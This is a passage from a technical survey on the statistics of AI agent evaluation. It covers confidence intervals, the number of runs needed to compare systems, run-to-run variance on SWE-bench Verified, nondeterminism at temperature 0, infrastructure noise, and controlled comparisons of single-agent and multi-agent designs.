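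The approximation fails most visibly near 0% and 100%. If a system solves every task, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has zero width. ChatEval, another multi-agent system tested by Fu and colleagues, solved 1 of 30 AIME problems in its first run. The normal interval for that result runs from −3.1% to 9.8%, although accuracy cannot be negative.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives 0.6% to 16.7% here. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely gives 0.8% to 16.7%. Ordinary statistics software can calculate both.

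Comparisons can fail in the same way on larger benchmarks. If one system leads another by four tasks out of 131, the evidence for a difference is strongest when the leader solves four tasks that the other misses and misses none that the other solves. In that case, a paired comparison with the normal approximation puts the lead at 2.03 standard errors, just past the 5% threshold, but the sign test gives a p-value of 12.5% because only four tasks distinguish the systems. For small paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that accounts for the correlation between the systems.

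Miller, by contrast, recommends the central limit theorem as the default for evaluations with many questions. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, and the choice of interval makes little difference on GSM8K or DROP. On AIME the better interval is worth using, but omitting a task-sampling error of 9 points while reporting a spread of 1.9 is a larger mistake than using the worse interval.

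### How many runs a comparison needs

Bjarnason and colleagues derive the number of runs needed to detect a given difference on a fixed set of tasks. Suppose both systems have a run-to-run spread of σ and each runs n times. The standard error of the difference between their means is σ√(2/n). Two requirements then determine n:

- A test at the 5% level counts a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.
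- For 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real difference four times out of five, the true difference Δ must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold.

So Δ must be at least 2.80 × σ√(2/n). Solving for n gives:

n ≥ 2 × (2.80 × σ/Δ)² = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

With a spread (σ) of 1.5 points, the median in their experiments, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 9 runs per system (15.7 × (1.5/2)² = 8.8). Detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36 runs (15.7 × (1.5/1)² = 35.3), because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula assumes the researcher already knows σ, and estimating it from the same runs adds about one run per system.

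Three runs per system can reliably detect only a large difference. If the standard deviation between runs is known to be 1.5 points, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power is 3.4 points. If the standard deviation has to be estimated from the same runs, the smallest detectable difference rises to about 4.6 points. The higher average still usually identifies the better system, even when the difference is too small to detect reliably. With the same standard deviation of 1.5 points, a system that is truly 2 points better has the higher three-run average about 95% of the time, and one that is 1 point better has it about 79% of the time.

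When the true differences between agents are small compared with the spread between runs, even their ranking is unreliable. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of a coding agent and a model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. Comparisons based on three of those runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Confirming the differences between agents would take an estimated 39 to 113 runs of each.

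None of these run counts allows for task sampling. Nine runs can show that a 2-point lead on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified is not luck, but not that it would hold on 500 others. For that, Miller's formula gives the number of tasks:

N = 7.85 × (Var(p_A − p_B) + (E[p_A(1 − p_A)] + E[p_B(1 − p_B)])/m)/Δ²

The 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before that number is rounded. With evenly spread success probabilities and a correlation of 0.5 between the systems, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,700 tasks if each system runs three times, and 727 with unlimited runs. Miller's figure for unlimited runs is 969 because it carries over the slip about pairing. Benchmarks on which both systems solve nearly everything need fewer tasks, because both terms are smaller there. Even so, a test set of 131 programming problems is too small to establish the one- and two-point gains that many agent papers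 report, however many times each system runs.

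## Experiments that repeat the same evaluation many times

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary between runs, using three open models. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it trained further on coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from Mistral.

### Ten runs on SWE-bench Verified

Each model ran in two scaffolds, nano-agent and R2E-Gym. The researchers wrote nano-agent, so none of the models had trained on it, while DeepSWE-preview was trained in R2E-Gym. Each pairing of model and scaffold ran at its usual temperature and at temperature 0, which gave 12 configurations. Each configuration ran ten times over all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The table gives the mean percentage solved and the standard deviation across the ten runs.

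| Model | Scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored between 21.4% and 26.4% at its usual temperature, and a paper based on a single run could have reported either figure. The range tends to grow with the number of runs. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, three runs span 2.5 points on average and ten runs span 4.6.

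Some differences are far too large to be due to chance. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym. This gap is nearly 20 times the standard deviation, so one run with each would have been enough to detect it.

The totals also don't show how often an agent solves a task on one attempt and fails it on another. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, but it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and only 15.5% on all five (pass^5). For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, pass@1 was 63.5%, pass@5 was 76.2% and pass^5 was 49.1%.

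The 24.9-point gap that Bjarnason and colleagues report as their largest is the gain from pass@1 to pass@5 for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0. Five attempts raised the share of solved tasks from 35.4% to about 60%. Their results section describes the gap this way, but their introduction and conclusion describe it as the difference between the best case (pass@k) and the worst case (pass^k). That cannot be right, because the difference between pass@5 and pass^5 is already 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview and 27.1 for Devstral-2.

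### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread in any of the six pairings, even though a model at temperature 0 always picks the most likely next token and so should produce the same output for the same input. The spread stayed the same in two pairings and rose in four, although none of the increases is statistically significant with ten runs. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other.

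The variation starts with rounding. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. When a server runs a language model, the order depends on the hardware, on how the software divides the work and on how many requests the server handles together. The resulting differences are tiny and usually harmless. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model outputs, and the model then generates the rest of its answer from a different text.

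In an agent system, that different text can lead to a different command. The command then returns different output, which the model reads, so the next step differs more. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, two runs typically diverged at the 5th token at temperature 1.0 and at the 56th at temperature 0, which is still within the first 1% of an attempt.

In one SWE-bench task, the agent has to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a Python web framework. The class splits a long list into pages, and the new method lets a program loop over those pages directly. Two runs of Qwen3-32B on this task at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code".

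The first run then searched only one file. This was the right file, but the agent inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the syntax, and the run failed. The second run searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. This example shows how a small difference can grow, but it does not prove that the narrower search caused the failure, since the runs also differed at every later step. The experiment also did not separate the effects of rounding in the model from those of variation in the tools, such as a command that takes longer in one run than in another.

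In longer tasks, an early difference between runs has more time to grow. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where agents do office work in web applications, one model scored 0.80 on an expenses task in one run and 0.10 in another. *SaaS-Bench* reports the most variation on tasks that involve several applications. Bjarnason and colleagues also expect scores to vary more on longer tasks, but they did not test this.

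### Repeated runs on other benchmarks

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could identify which component caused each of 90 failures in cloud software. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran three times on the mid-tier model GPT-6 Luna and found the cause in 62%, 69% and 76% of cases. A simpler agent that queries the data with SQL scored between 66% and 71% on the same model. The two agents' averages are almost equal, but a single run of each could have put either one ahead by several points.

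Codex's scores on three runs have a standard deviation of 6.7 points. If results varied independently from case to case, the standard deviation would be only about 3.6 points, given how many cases Codex solved in some runs but not others. Something may have raised or lowered results across whole runs, but three runs are too few to rule out chance.

*ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai et al., 2026) contains 107 planning problems, such as routing vehicles or scheduling staff. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 27% of them on average over three runs. It solved 47 at least once but only 14 in all three runs. Of the 34 hardest problems, it solved 11 at least once and one in all three runs. The researchers chose one of the three runs because it was close to their main result, so the true spread between runs may be larger than reported.

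*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) tested 12 models on 119 Chinese chess endgames that the first player can always win. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 22.1% of its games. It played each endgame three times, and won at least once in 46 of them but all three times in only 7.

The same researchers measured how much the score varies with the size of the benchmark. They drew many random subsets of their positions and recalculated Gemini's score on each one. With 10 positions, 95% of the scores fell between 3.3% and 43.3%. With 100, they fell between 19.7% and 24.3%. Much of that narrowing occurs because any two subsets of 100 drawn from the 119 positions share at least 81 positions. Chai and colleagues warn that the ranges do not apply to new positions. Their published win counts imply that 100 new positions of the same kind would give scores between about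 16% and 28%.

An agent can also be very consistent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer. The agent got full credit on 42 tasks in every run, on two tasks in four of the five runs, and on the other six in none. Its average score, including partial credit, was 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The standard deviation could be that large only if the agent failed both of the tasks it failed once in the same run.

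| System | Benchmark | Attempts (k) | pass@1 | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | OSWorld (50 tasks, full credit only) | 5 | 87.2% | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | ORAgentBench | 3 | 27.1% | 43.9% | 13.1% |
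| Gemini 3.1 Pro | XiangqiBench | 3 | 22.1% | 38.7% | 5.9% |

More attempts widen the gap between pass@k and pass^k, so rows with different k are not directly comparable.

An agent's total score can stay stable across runs while its results on individual test cases change. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of a coding agent under the same conditions. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. These changes largely cancelled out in the total.

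Other agents varied much more. *AgentSWE* (2026) reports results for one unchanged agent, evaluated four or five times on each of five benchmarks. The standard deviation of its scores was 4.5 points on a customer-service benchmark, 14.5 on TerminalBench and 20.8 on PinchBench. If tasks pass or fail independently, the true standard deviation can reach 20 points only when the test set has about six tasks or fewer. In a larger test set, a true standard deviation that high would mean that something raised or lowered many task scores together in the same run.

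The way researchers combine repeated runs can introduce an error. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make software run faster, reports the run with the median reward on each task. For the model Hy3, this gives 9.76%, which is lower than the score of any of its three full runs (11.16%, 12.05% and 12.17%). If a model succeeds on a task once in three attempts, the median run is a failure, so the reported score leaves out a success that an average would include.

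Reporting only the best run overstates an agent's usual accuracy. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), the best of four runs beats the average of the four in all 76 configurations, by 19.4 points in one case on a set of SWE-bench tasks. The best can never be below the average, so the count of 76 shows only that no agent got the same results in all four runs. The size of the gap is more informative because it shows how much a paper could raise its reported score by choosing the best run.

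### Whether stronger models vary less

In the tests by Bi and colleagues, results varied much less with a stronger model. Codex and the SQL agent, when using GPT-6 Luna, each had inconsistent results on about a third of the cases, solving them in some runs but not others. With the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, that share fell to 7–8%, and Codex's three scores were all between 86.7% and 87.8%.

Higher accuracy explains some of this improvement, because a system that solves nearly every case can't vary much between runs. If every case were equally hard, raising Codex's accuracy from 69% to 87% would cut the share of mixed results from 64% to 34%. The actual drop was much larger, so Sol was also more consistent than its accuracy alone would imply.

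Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, found a less regular pattern. They compared GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, and asked each question 64 times. Their measure of consistency is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between questions. With p as the chance of answering a question correctly:

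ICC = Var(p) / (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)])

An ICC of 1 means the system answers each question correctly either every time or never. An ICC of 0 means every question has the same chance of success, so all the variation in results is random. The table covers GAIA's three difficulty levels and FRAMES, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The last column gives the variance within a question, E[p(1 − p)], calculated from the published figures.

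| Questions | Accuracy, GPT-4o → GPT-5 | ICC, GPT-4o → GPT-5 | Variance within a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 (53) | 22.7% → 62.3% | 0.56 → 0.77 | 0.08 → 0.05 |
| GAIA Level 2 (86) | 23.2% → 54.2% | 0.66 → 0.75 | 0.06 → 0.06 |
| GAIA Level 3 (26) | 6.6% → 44.2% | 0.30 → 0.63 | 0.04 → 0.09 |
| FRAMES (50) | 63.5% → 77.3% | 0.74 → 0.50 | 0.06 → 0.09 |

Mustahsan and colleagues interpret the higher ICC on Level 3 as a sign that GPT-5 is more consistent. But the variance within a question was twice as high for GPT-5 as for GPT-4o, so its score on those 26 questions would vary more from run to run. The standard deviation would be about 6 points for GPT-5 and 4 for GPT-4o, which varied less because it failed nearly every time. GPT-5's ICC was higher because it answered some questions reliably and others hardly at all, so the differences between questions were much larger. On FRAMES,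 GPT-5 was more accurate but less consistent by both measures.

A stronger model varies less between runs on tasks it now solves almost every time, and more on tasks that used to be impossible and that it now sometimes solves. Hy4-Preview, the best model in *Accelerate Bench*, averaged 35.8% with a spread of 3.9 points, while the weakest, Hy3, averaged 11.8% with a spread of 0.6 points. Researchers who test a new model cannot assume that its spread will match an older model's.

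Two or three runs are also too few to estimate the ICC well. For GPT-4o on Level 3, the estimate was 0.43 with two attempts per question and 0.30 with 64. With so few attempts, some questions look easier than others by luck, and the calculation treats this as a real difference in difficulty.

### Machine resources, time limits and failed calls

Agents that run programs need memory, processor time and a working network, so their scores depend partly on the machines they run on. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, limits the time and memory for each task. In Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, scores on this benchmark differed by 6 points between the setups with the most and the least resources. According to ZenML's summary, allowing up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented spurious failures, while larger allowances helped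 agents solve additional tasks.

The model's speed also affects its score. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that removing the time and memory limits raised pass@1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a few tasks that agents solved reliably when they had enough time. Slow servers and repeated requests count against the time limit, so the same agent's score can vary with server load.

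Time limits can also create an apparent difference between scaffolds. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of failed attempts on a repaired version of Terminal-Bench had run out of time. When they extended the limit, a 20-point gap between scaffolds running GPT 5.4 disappeared, and a 30-point gap with GPT 5.4 mini shrank to 5 points. Most of the apparent advantage had come from speed. A multi-agent system whose agents wait for one another could lose points in the same way.

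How much the limits affect scores depends on the benchmark. In *AgenticDataBench* (2026), which covers data-science tasks, fewer than 0.6% of tasks hit the overall limits. Raising the limits did not significantly improve scores and mostly let agents repeat unproductive steps for longer. Terminal-Bench set the limits for version 4.0 by running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing a level that no longer affected the results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

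Failed calls to a model's server are hard to notice when an evaluation records them as the agent's decisions. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), agents order stock for companies in a simulated supply chain. In the first round, 22 of 288 calls to a DeepSeek model and 8 calls to GPT-6 Luna failed. The simulation treated each failure as an order of zero and recorded a rule violation.

Luna's failures stopped once the researchers kept to its limit of 20 requests a minute. Seven of DeepSeek's failures remained in the second round. In each, the model used all 12,000 of its allowed output tokens on hidden reasoning and gave no answer. Failures caused by a rate limit come from the evaluation setup, but failing to answer within a generous token limit is arguably a failure of the model.

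Researchers also differ in how they score failed attempts. Mustahsan and colleagues count timeouts and unrecoverable errors as wrong answers, while Chai and colleagues exclude attempts that end in server errors. If 5% of attempts fail at random and the system solves 60% of the rest, its accuracy is 57% if failures count as wrong and 60% if they are excluded. Excluding failures can also make a system look more accurate than it is, because long attempts, which are often at hard tasks, make more calls and so have more chances to fail. A paper should state how many attempts failed for reasons outside the system and how it scored them.

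### What repeating the same tasks cannot reveal

Ten runs of DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym reduced the standard error from run-to-run variation to about 0.5 points, but the error from task sampling remained about 1.5 points.

Repeating an evaluation also repeats faults in the grader, such as the narrow tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, and faults in the environment. In the Chinese chess experiment, the models received a message after every move about whether either side was in check. Because of a software error, all 57,000 messages read "No", including those after moves that gave check. Chai and colleagues corrected the scoring afterwards, but they could not tell how the models would have played with accurate information.

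Tasks can also change between one set of runs and the next. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 43% of those had problems because a software package, website or other outside resource had changed since the benchmark's release. Ten runs in the same week would give consistent results because they would all use the same broken task. The researchers detected many of these changes by rerunning each task's reference solution, which should always pass. Together, the repairs moved some of the 19 agents tested by up to three places in the ranking.

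## Comparisons with the same model, tools and grader

When a paper reports that several agents outperform one, the two systems often differ in other ways too, such as the model, tools or grader. Three studies compared single-agent and multi-agent systems with most of those differences removed, but the systems in each study still differed in something besides the number of agents.

### Six designs against one controller

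Fu and colleagues rebuilt six published multi-agent designs inside one framework. All six share GPT-4.1, the tools available for each benchmark and the grading rules with the single agent, BenchAgent Core. Each system attempted the same 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks in three runs. The designs divide the work in different ways:

- EvoAgent starts each task with three agents that have different instructions. A model combines those instructions into five new sets, then alters these to make eight more. The system ranks the candidates by how well their answers agree, and a model merges five of the answers into one.
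- Debate has two identical agents that take turns for three rounds, after which an aggregator writes the answer.
- ChatEval has experts in mathematics, logic and critical thinking, who speak in turn for two rounds. An extractor then produces the final answer.
- Jarvis has a controller that splits the request into parts, hands them to executors and combines the results.
- CAMEL pairs a "user" that gives instructions with an "assistant" that carries them out, for up to three rounds.
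- AutoGen has a solver that revises its answer after comments from a critic, for up to five rounds.

Of the six designs, only EvoAgent beat the single agent overall. It scored about three points higher in every run, and the other five scored lower in every run.

| System | Accuracy, ten benchmarks | Difference from single agent | Tokens, relative to single agent | GAIA, GPT-4.1 | GAIA, Qwen3-32B |
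|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | | 1.00 | 37.6% | 30.9% |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | +3.05 | 1.27 | 36.4% | 24.2% |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | −1.71 | 4.34 | 38.2% | 19.4% |
| Debate | 74.7% | −1.96 | 1.39 | 37.0% | 17.6% |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | −7.33 | 0.36 | 46.7% | 26.1% |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | −8.06 | 0.33 | 39.4% | 25.5% |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | −8.76 | 0.49 | 35.8% | 18.8% |

The results vary widely by benchmark, which the overall figures don't show. ChatEval scored 22 points higher than the single agent on IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions, but solved only 4% of AIME, where the single agent solved 49%. All six designs beat the single agent on MBPP, but none beat it on AIME, GSM8K or MMLU-Pro.

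### Where EvoAgent's gain comes from

Over three runs, EvoAgent solved 302 more tasks than the single agent. The table adds up the correct answers from all three.

| Benchmark | Single agent | EvoAgent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 940 | 1,135 | +195 |
| HotpotQA | 757 | 838 | +81 |
| DROP | 1,082 | 1,134 | +52 |
| MBPP | 701 | 739 | +38 |
| IFEval | 757 | 787 | +30 |
| GSM8K | 1,130 | 1,128 | −2 |
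| MMLU-Pro | 1,036 | 1,029 | −7 |
| AIME | 44 | 33 | −11 |
| HumanEval | 334 | 319 | −15 |
| MATH | 812 | 753 | −59 |
| Total | 7,593 | 7,895 | +302 |

BBH, the set of reasoning puzzles, accounts for 195 of the 302 (65%). Without it, EvoAgent's lead falls from 3.05 points to 1.2. Giving every benchmark equal weight also cuts the lead to 1.2 points, because AIME, where EvoAgent loses by 12 points, then makes up a tenth of the average instead of a hundredth.

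The next largest gains are on HotpotQA and DROP, where Fu and colleagues accept any answer with a token F1 of at least 0.3. Excluding HotpotQA, DROP and BBH, EvoAgent solved 26 fewer tasks than the single agent across the remaining seven benchmarks.

Part of the BBH gain could come from answer format, since the grader can reject the right option if it is not given as a letter. All seven systems use the same model, yet their BBH scores run from 53% to 95%, a wide range for differences in reasoning alone. Reading a sample of the single agent's rejected answers would show how often they were correct but in the wrong format.

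EvoAgent's method also resembles self-consistency, since it generates many answers and favours those that agree. Fu and colleagues did not test a simple vote over several answers from the single agent, so the evolving instructions may have contributed nothing to the gain.

The token counts do not help explain it. EvoAgent's recorded token use was lower than the single agent's on BBH (8,777 per task against 13,052), DROP and HotpotQA, which is surprising for a design with up to 16 candidate agents per task. Fu and colleagues did not fill in missing usage records, so the true figures may be higher.

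### A different order on GAIA

The systems ranked differently on GAIA, where each ran once. EvoAgent solved 60 of the 165 tasks and the single agent 62, although EvoAgent used 3.4 times as many tokens. Jarvis, fifth of the seven systems on the other benchmarks, came first with 77. Its 9.1-point lead over the single agent is about 1.7 standard errors, assuming the two results are independent, so chance could explain it. When Qwen3-32B replaced GPT-4.1, the other six systems all scored 5 to 13 points below the single agent.

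Fu and colleagues reported a much higher score in a separate trial, which ran Anthropic's Claude Code on GPT-4.1 as a team with a planner, a solver, a verifier and a writer. The team solved 110 of the GAIA tasks with about a ninth of the single agent's tokens. The team ran with different software and limits, so the trial is weak evidence about the effect of the number of agents.

The agent team also did better on the hardest tasks (69% solved) than on the easiest (60%), which is odd because every other system running on GPT-4.1 did much better on the easiest. In one published trace, the solver gives the correct count from an online database, but the trace records no search. The agents read their tasks from validation files, which also contain the answers in GAIA's public release, so they could have seen the answers unless the researchers had removed them.

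### Correct answers lost before the final output

A multi-agent system can find the right answer and still submit a wrong one. Fu and colleagues looked for this in one ChatEval run on GSM8K by comparing the mathematics expert's first answer with the final output on the 371 problems where that first answer was a readable number.

| | Final output correct | Final output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 314 | 36 |
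| First answer wrong | 6 | 15 |

The first answers were 94.3% correct and the final outputs 86.3%, so the rest of the process lowered accuracy by eight percentage points. The sample slightly favours the first answers because only they had to be readable to be included. Even so, a split of 36 to 6 is far too uneven to be chance.

Some errors arise after the experts' discussion, when the system extracts its final answer. In one problem, a person has 3 apples, 5 bananas and 6 oranges and eats 2 pieces of fruit. The mathematics expert and the last expert to speak both correctly answered 12, but the system's final output was 10. On a GAIA task, the mathematics expert gave the correct answer, "Finance", all four times, but the system submitted "clothing". Fu and colleagues did not count how many of the 36 losses happened at this last stage. If most did, a better extractor would recover much of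 the lost accuracy.

Discussion can also repair errors. On a problem about two workers' wages, the mathematics expert first answered −10, then corrected it to 20 after the others pointed out which pay rates to compare.

Whether such a process helps depends on how often the first answer is right. Let a be the accuracy of the first answer, l the share of correct answers that the process loses and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The process raises accuracy only if:

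(1 − a) × c > a × l, or a < c/(c + l)

Here l is 36/350, or 10.3%, and c is 6/21, or 28.6%. At those rates, ChatEval would raise accuracy only if the first answer were right less than 74% of the time. This threshold is rough because it is based on six corrections, and the rates clearly vary between benchmarks. The single agent scores below 74% on both IFEval and AIME, yet ChatEval raised accuracy on one and sharply lowered it on the other.

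### What the shared framework left unequal

The step limits apply to each run of an agent, not to the whole system. The single agent gets 15 steps per task, while each of the two debating agents gets 15 steps per turn and each EvoAgent candidate gets 15 steps. Access to tools also differs. In CAMEL, the two roles talk without tools, and only the agent that writes the final answer can use them.

The single agent's search helper, which some researchers would count as a second agent, is available only on HotpotQA and GAIA. The other nine benchmarks allow only Python.

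The results also come from rebuilt versions of the designs, which may do better or worse than the originals. ChatEval, for instance, was published as a way to evaluate text, and AutoGen is a general toolkit, represented here by one solver and one critic. Fu and colleagues compared official results with those from independent versions outside their framework on six benchmarks. For EvoAgent, the two differed by 6.8 points on average and by 12.7 on HumanEval, both more than its overall lead, though the underlying models may also have differed.

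### One model playing every role

Most multi-agent systems run all their agents on the same model and vary only the instructions and tools. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) argues that one agent can then do the work of all of them by playing each role in turn. A multi-agent workflow repeats three steps:

1. It chooses the next role from what has happened so far.
2. It sends the model that role's instructions and the history that the role is allowed to see.
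3. It runs any tool the model asks for and adds the results to the history.

A model keeps no memory between calls, so its output in step 2 depends only on the text it receives. A single program that supplies the same instructions and history will therefore get each possible output with the same probability. If this holds at the first call, the two systems have the same chance of reaching any given history before the second call, and so on to the end. The proof sets three conditions:

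- A tool always has the same effect when given the same input.
- The choice of the next role depends only on the visible history and the tools' results.
- The model generates text deterministically, or both systems use the same random numbers.

The third condition is stricter than necessary for the conclusion. Equal sampling settings are enough to make the probabilities equal, while shared random numbers would make the two transcripts identical.

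The argument has a more basic requirement, that each role receives the same text in both systems, and the experiment does not meet it. In the single-agent version, each role's instructions are added to one conversation that keeps all the earlier text. A reviewer that would receive only a draft in the multi-agent system also receives the reasoning behind it. If a workflow requires several independent answers, the agent can copy earlier answers when it writes later ones. The proof therefore does not predict the results, and the experiment tests whether the additional context helps or hurts.

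Keeping all the roles in one conversation can also save computation, because the model can reuse stored results from processing earlier text (the KV cache). Suppose a task takes 1,000 tokens and each of four roles adds 500. Separate agents that each read all the earlier text would process 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 and 2,500 tokens, or 7,000 in total, while a single conversation would process 2,500. For GPT-4o-mini, the paper calculates the savings from the final transcripts instead of measuring them.

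### Where the single agent matches and where it trails

The main test used GPT-4o-mini to run workflows found by AFlow and OneFlow on the six AFlow benchmarks, with three runs. OneFlow is a new method in which a second model revises each proposed workflow to make it cheaper.

| Benchmark | AFlow, separate agents | AFlow, one agent | OneFlow, separate agents | OneFlow, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
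| HumanEval | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* concludes that one agent "matches or slightly exceeds" the separate agents. Its results support this for OneFlow, but with AFlow's workflows the single agent scores lower on four of the six benchmarks and 1.2 points lower on average across all six. On HotpotQA it trails by 3.7 points, which variation between runs cannot explain, because neither version varied by more than 0.2 points.

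OneFlow is a weaker test of the claim because its workflows contain little to merge. On HumanEval, they produce about 200 output tokens per problem, compared with about 1,900 for AFlow's. On HotpotQA, the two OneFlow versions have the same score, spread, cost and token counts. The workflow there may consist of a single call. If so, the two versions are the same system, and their equal scores are not evidence for the claim.

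In a further test on HumanEval, having Qwen3-8B play every role in one conversation raised AFlow's score from 86.8% to 90.5%, a gain of about five problems out of 131, and OneFlow's from 87.0% to 87.4%. AFlow's speed barely changed, but OneFlow handled 31% fewer problems per second, despite the cache.

The single agent in these tests still follows the workflow's sequence of roles, checks and revisions, so the comparison tests only whether the roles need separate conversations. One step-by-step answer from GPT-4o-mini scored below both single-agent workflows on five of the six benchmarks. The workflow therefore seems to help, though it also makes more calls to the model.

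The argument does not cover systems that mix models. A workflow combining GPT-4o-mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 75.1 on HotpotQA, more than either single-agent version, but only 0.4 points more than Haiku alone scored with OneFlow (74.7).

### Errors in the baseline rows

Several rows in the same results table look wrong. On MATH, one answer scores 50.9%, while a vote over five answers scores 37.7%. Voting can reduce accuracy if the model's wrong answers agree with one another, but all methods ran at temperature 0, so the five answers should be nearly identical and the vote should score close to 50.9%. On GSM8K, voting gains 5.5 points, which is also hard to reconcile with a temperature of 0. The MATH result is more likely to come from a fault in how the system extracted or compared the voted answers than from a real loss of 13 points.

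The error matters because the vote is the only baseline in the table that samples several answers. On MATH, AFlow's separate agents score 17.9 points higher than the faulty vote but only 4.7 points higher than a single answer.

Two other rows, for chain-of-thought (the model reasons step by step) and MultiPersona (one model plays several characters), have the same mean on five of the six benchmarks and the same spread on three of those five. Different prompts would be unlikely to produce so many matches, so someone probably copied figures from one row into the other.

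The sixth MultiPersona figure, 89.1% on HumanEval with a spread of 0.2 points, has a separate issue. Three complete runs on 131 problems cannot produce that spread, because their standard deviation must be either zero or at least 0.36 points.

Some spreads are exactly 0.0. That could happen by chance on HumanEval, where AFlow may have solved 118 problems in every run. But all 12 results for Claude 3.5 Haiku have a spread of 0.0, including F1 averages over 800 questions, and their costs do not vary either. The researchers may have run Haiku once and entered a spread of zero, although the appendix describes these results as averages of three runs.

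These figures are from the January 2026 version of *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, which Fu and colleagues cite as an ICLR 2026 conference paper. A later version may have corrected them, so readers should check for one before relying on the baselines. The faulty rows do not affect the comparison between separate agents and one agent.

### Gains and losses by type of task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks in which an agent has to act, observe the result and adapt, whereas the first two studies mostly used questions that a model can answer without exploring an environment. The figures below are from the third version (April 2026), which tests 260 configurations, up from 180 in the first. A configuration is one model in one arrangement of agents on one benchmark. The third version covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and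 Anthropic, and adds SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench to the original four benchmarks.

Each model worked as a single agent and in four multi-agent arrangements:

- Independent: three agents work separately, and a last step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- Centralized: an orchestrator assigns work to three agents and combines their findings.
- Decentralized: three agents debate until they reach a consensus.
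- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also message one another.

The table gives the average success rate across models for the single agent and two of the arrangements.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Research on companies | 34.9% | 55% | 63.1% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
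| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across web pages | 31.8% | 21% | 31.9% |
| Workbench | Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | 56% | 62.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
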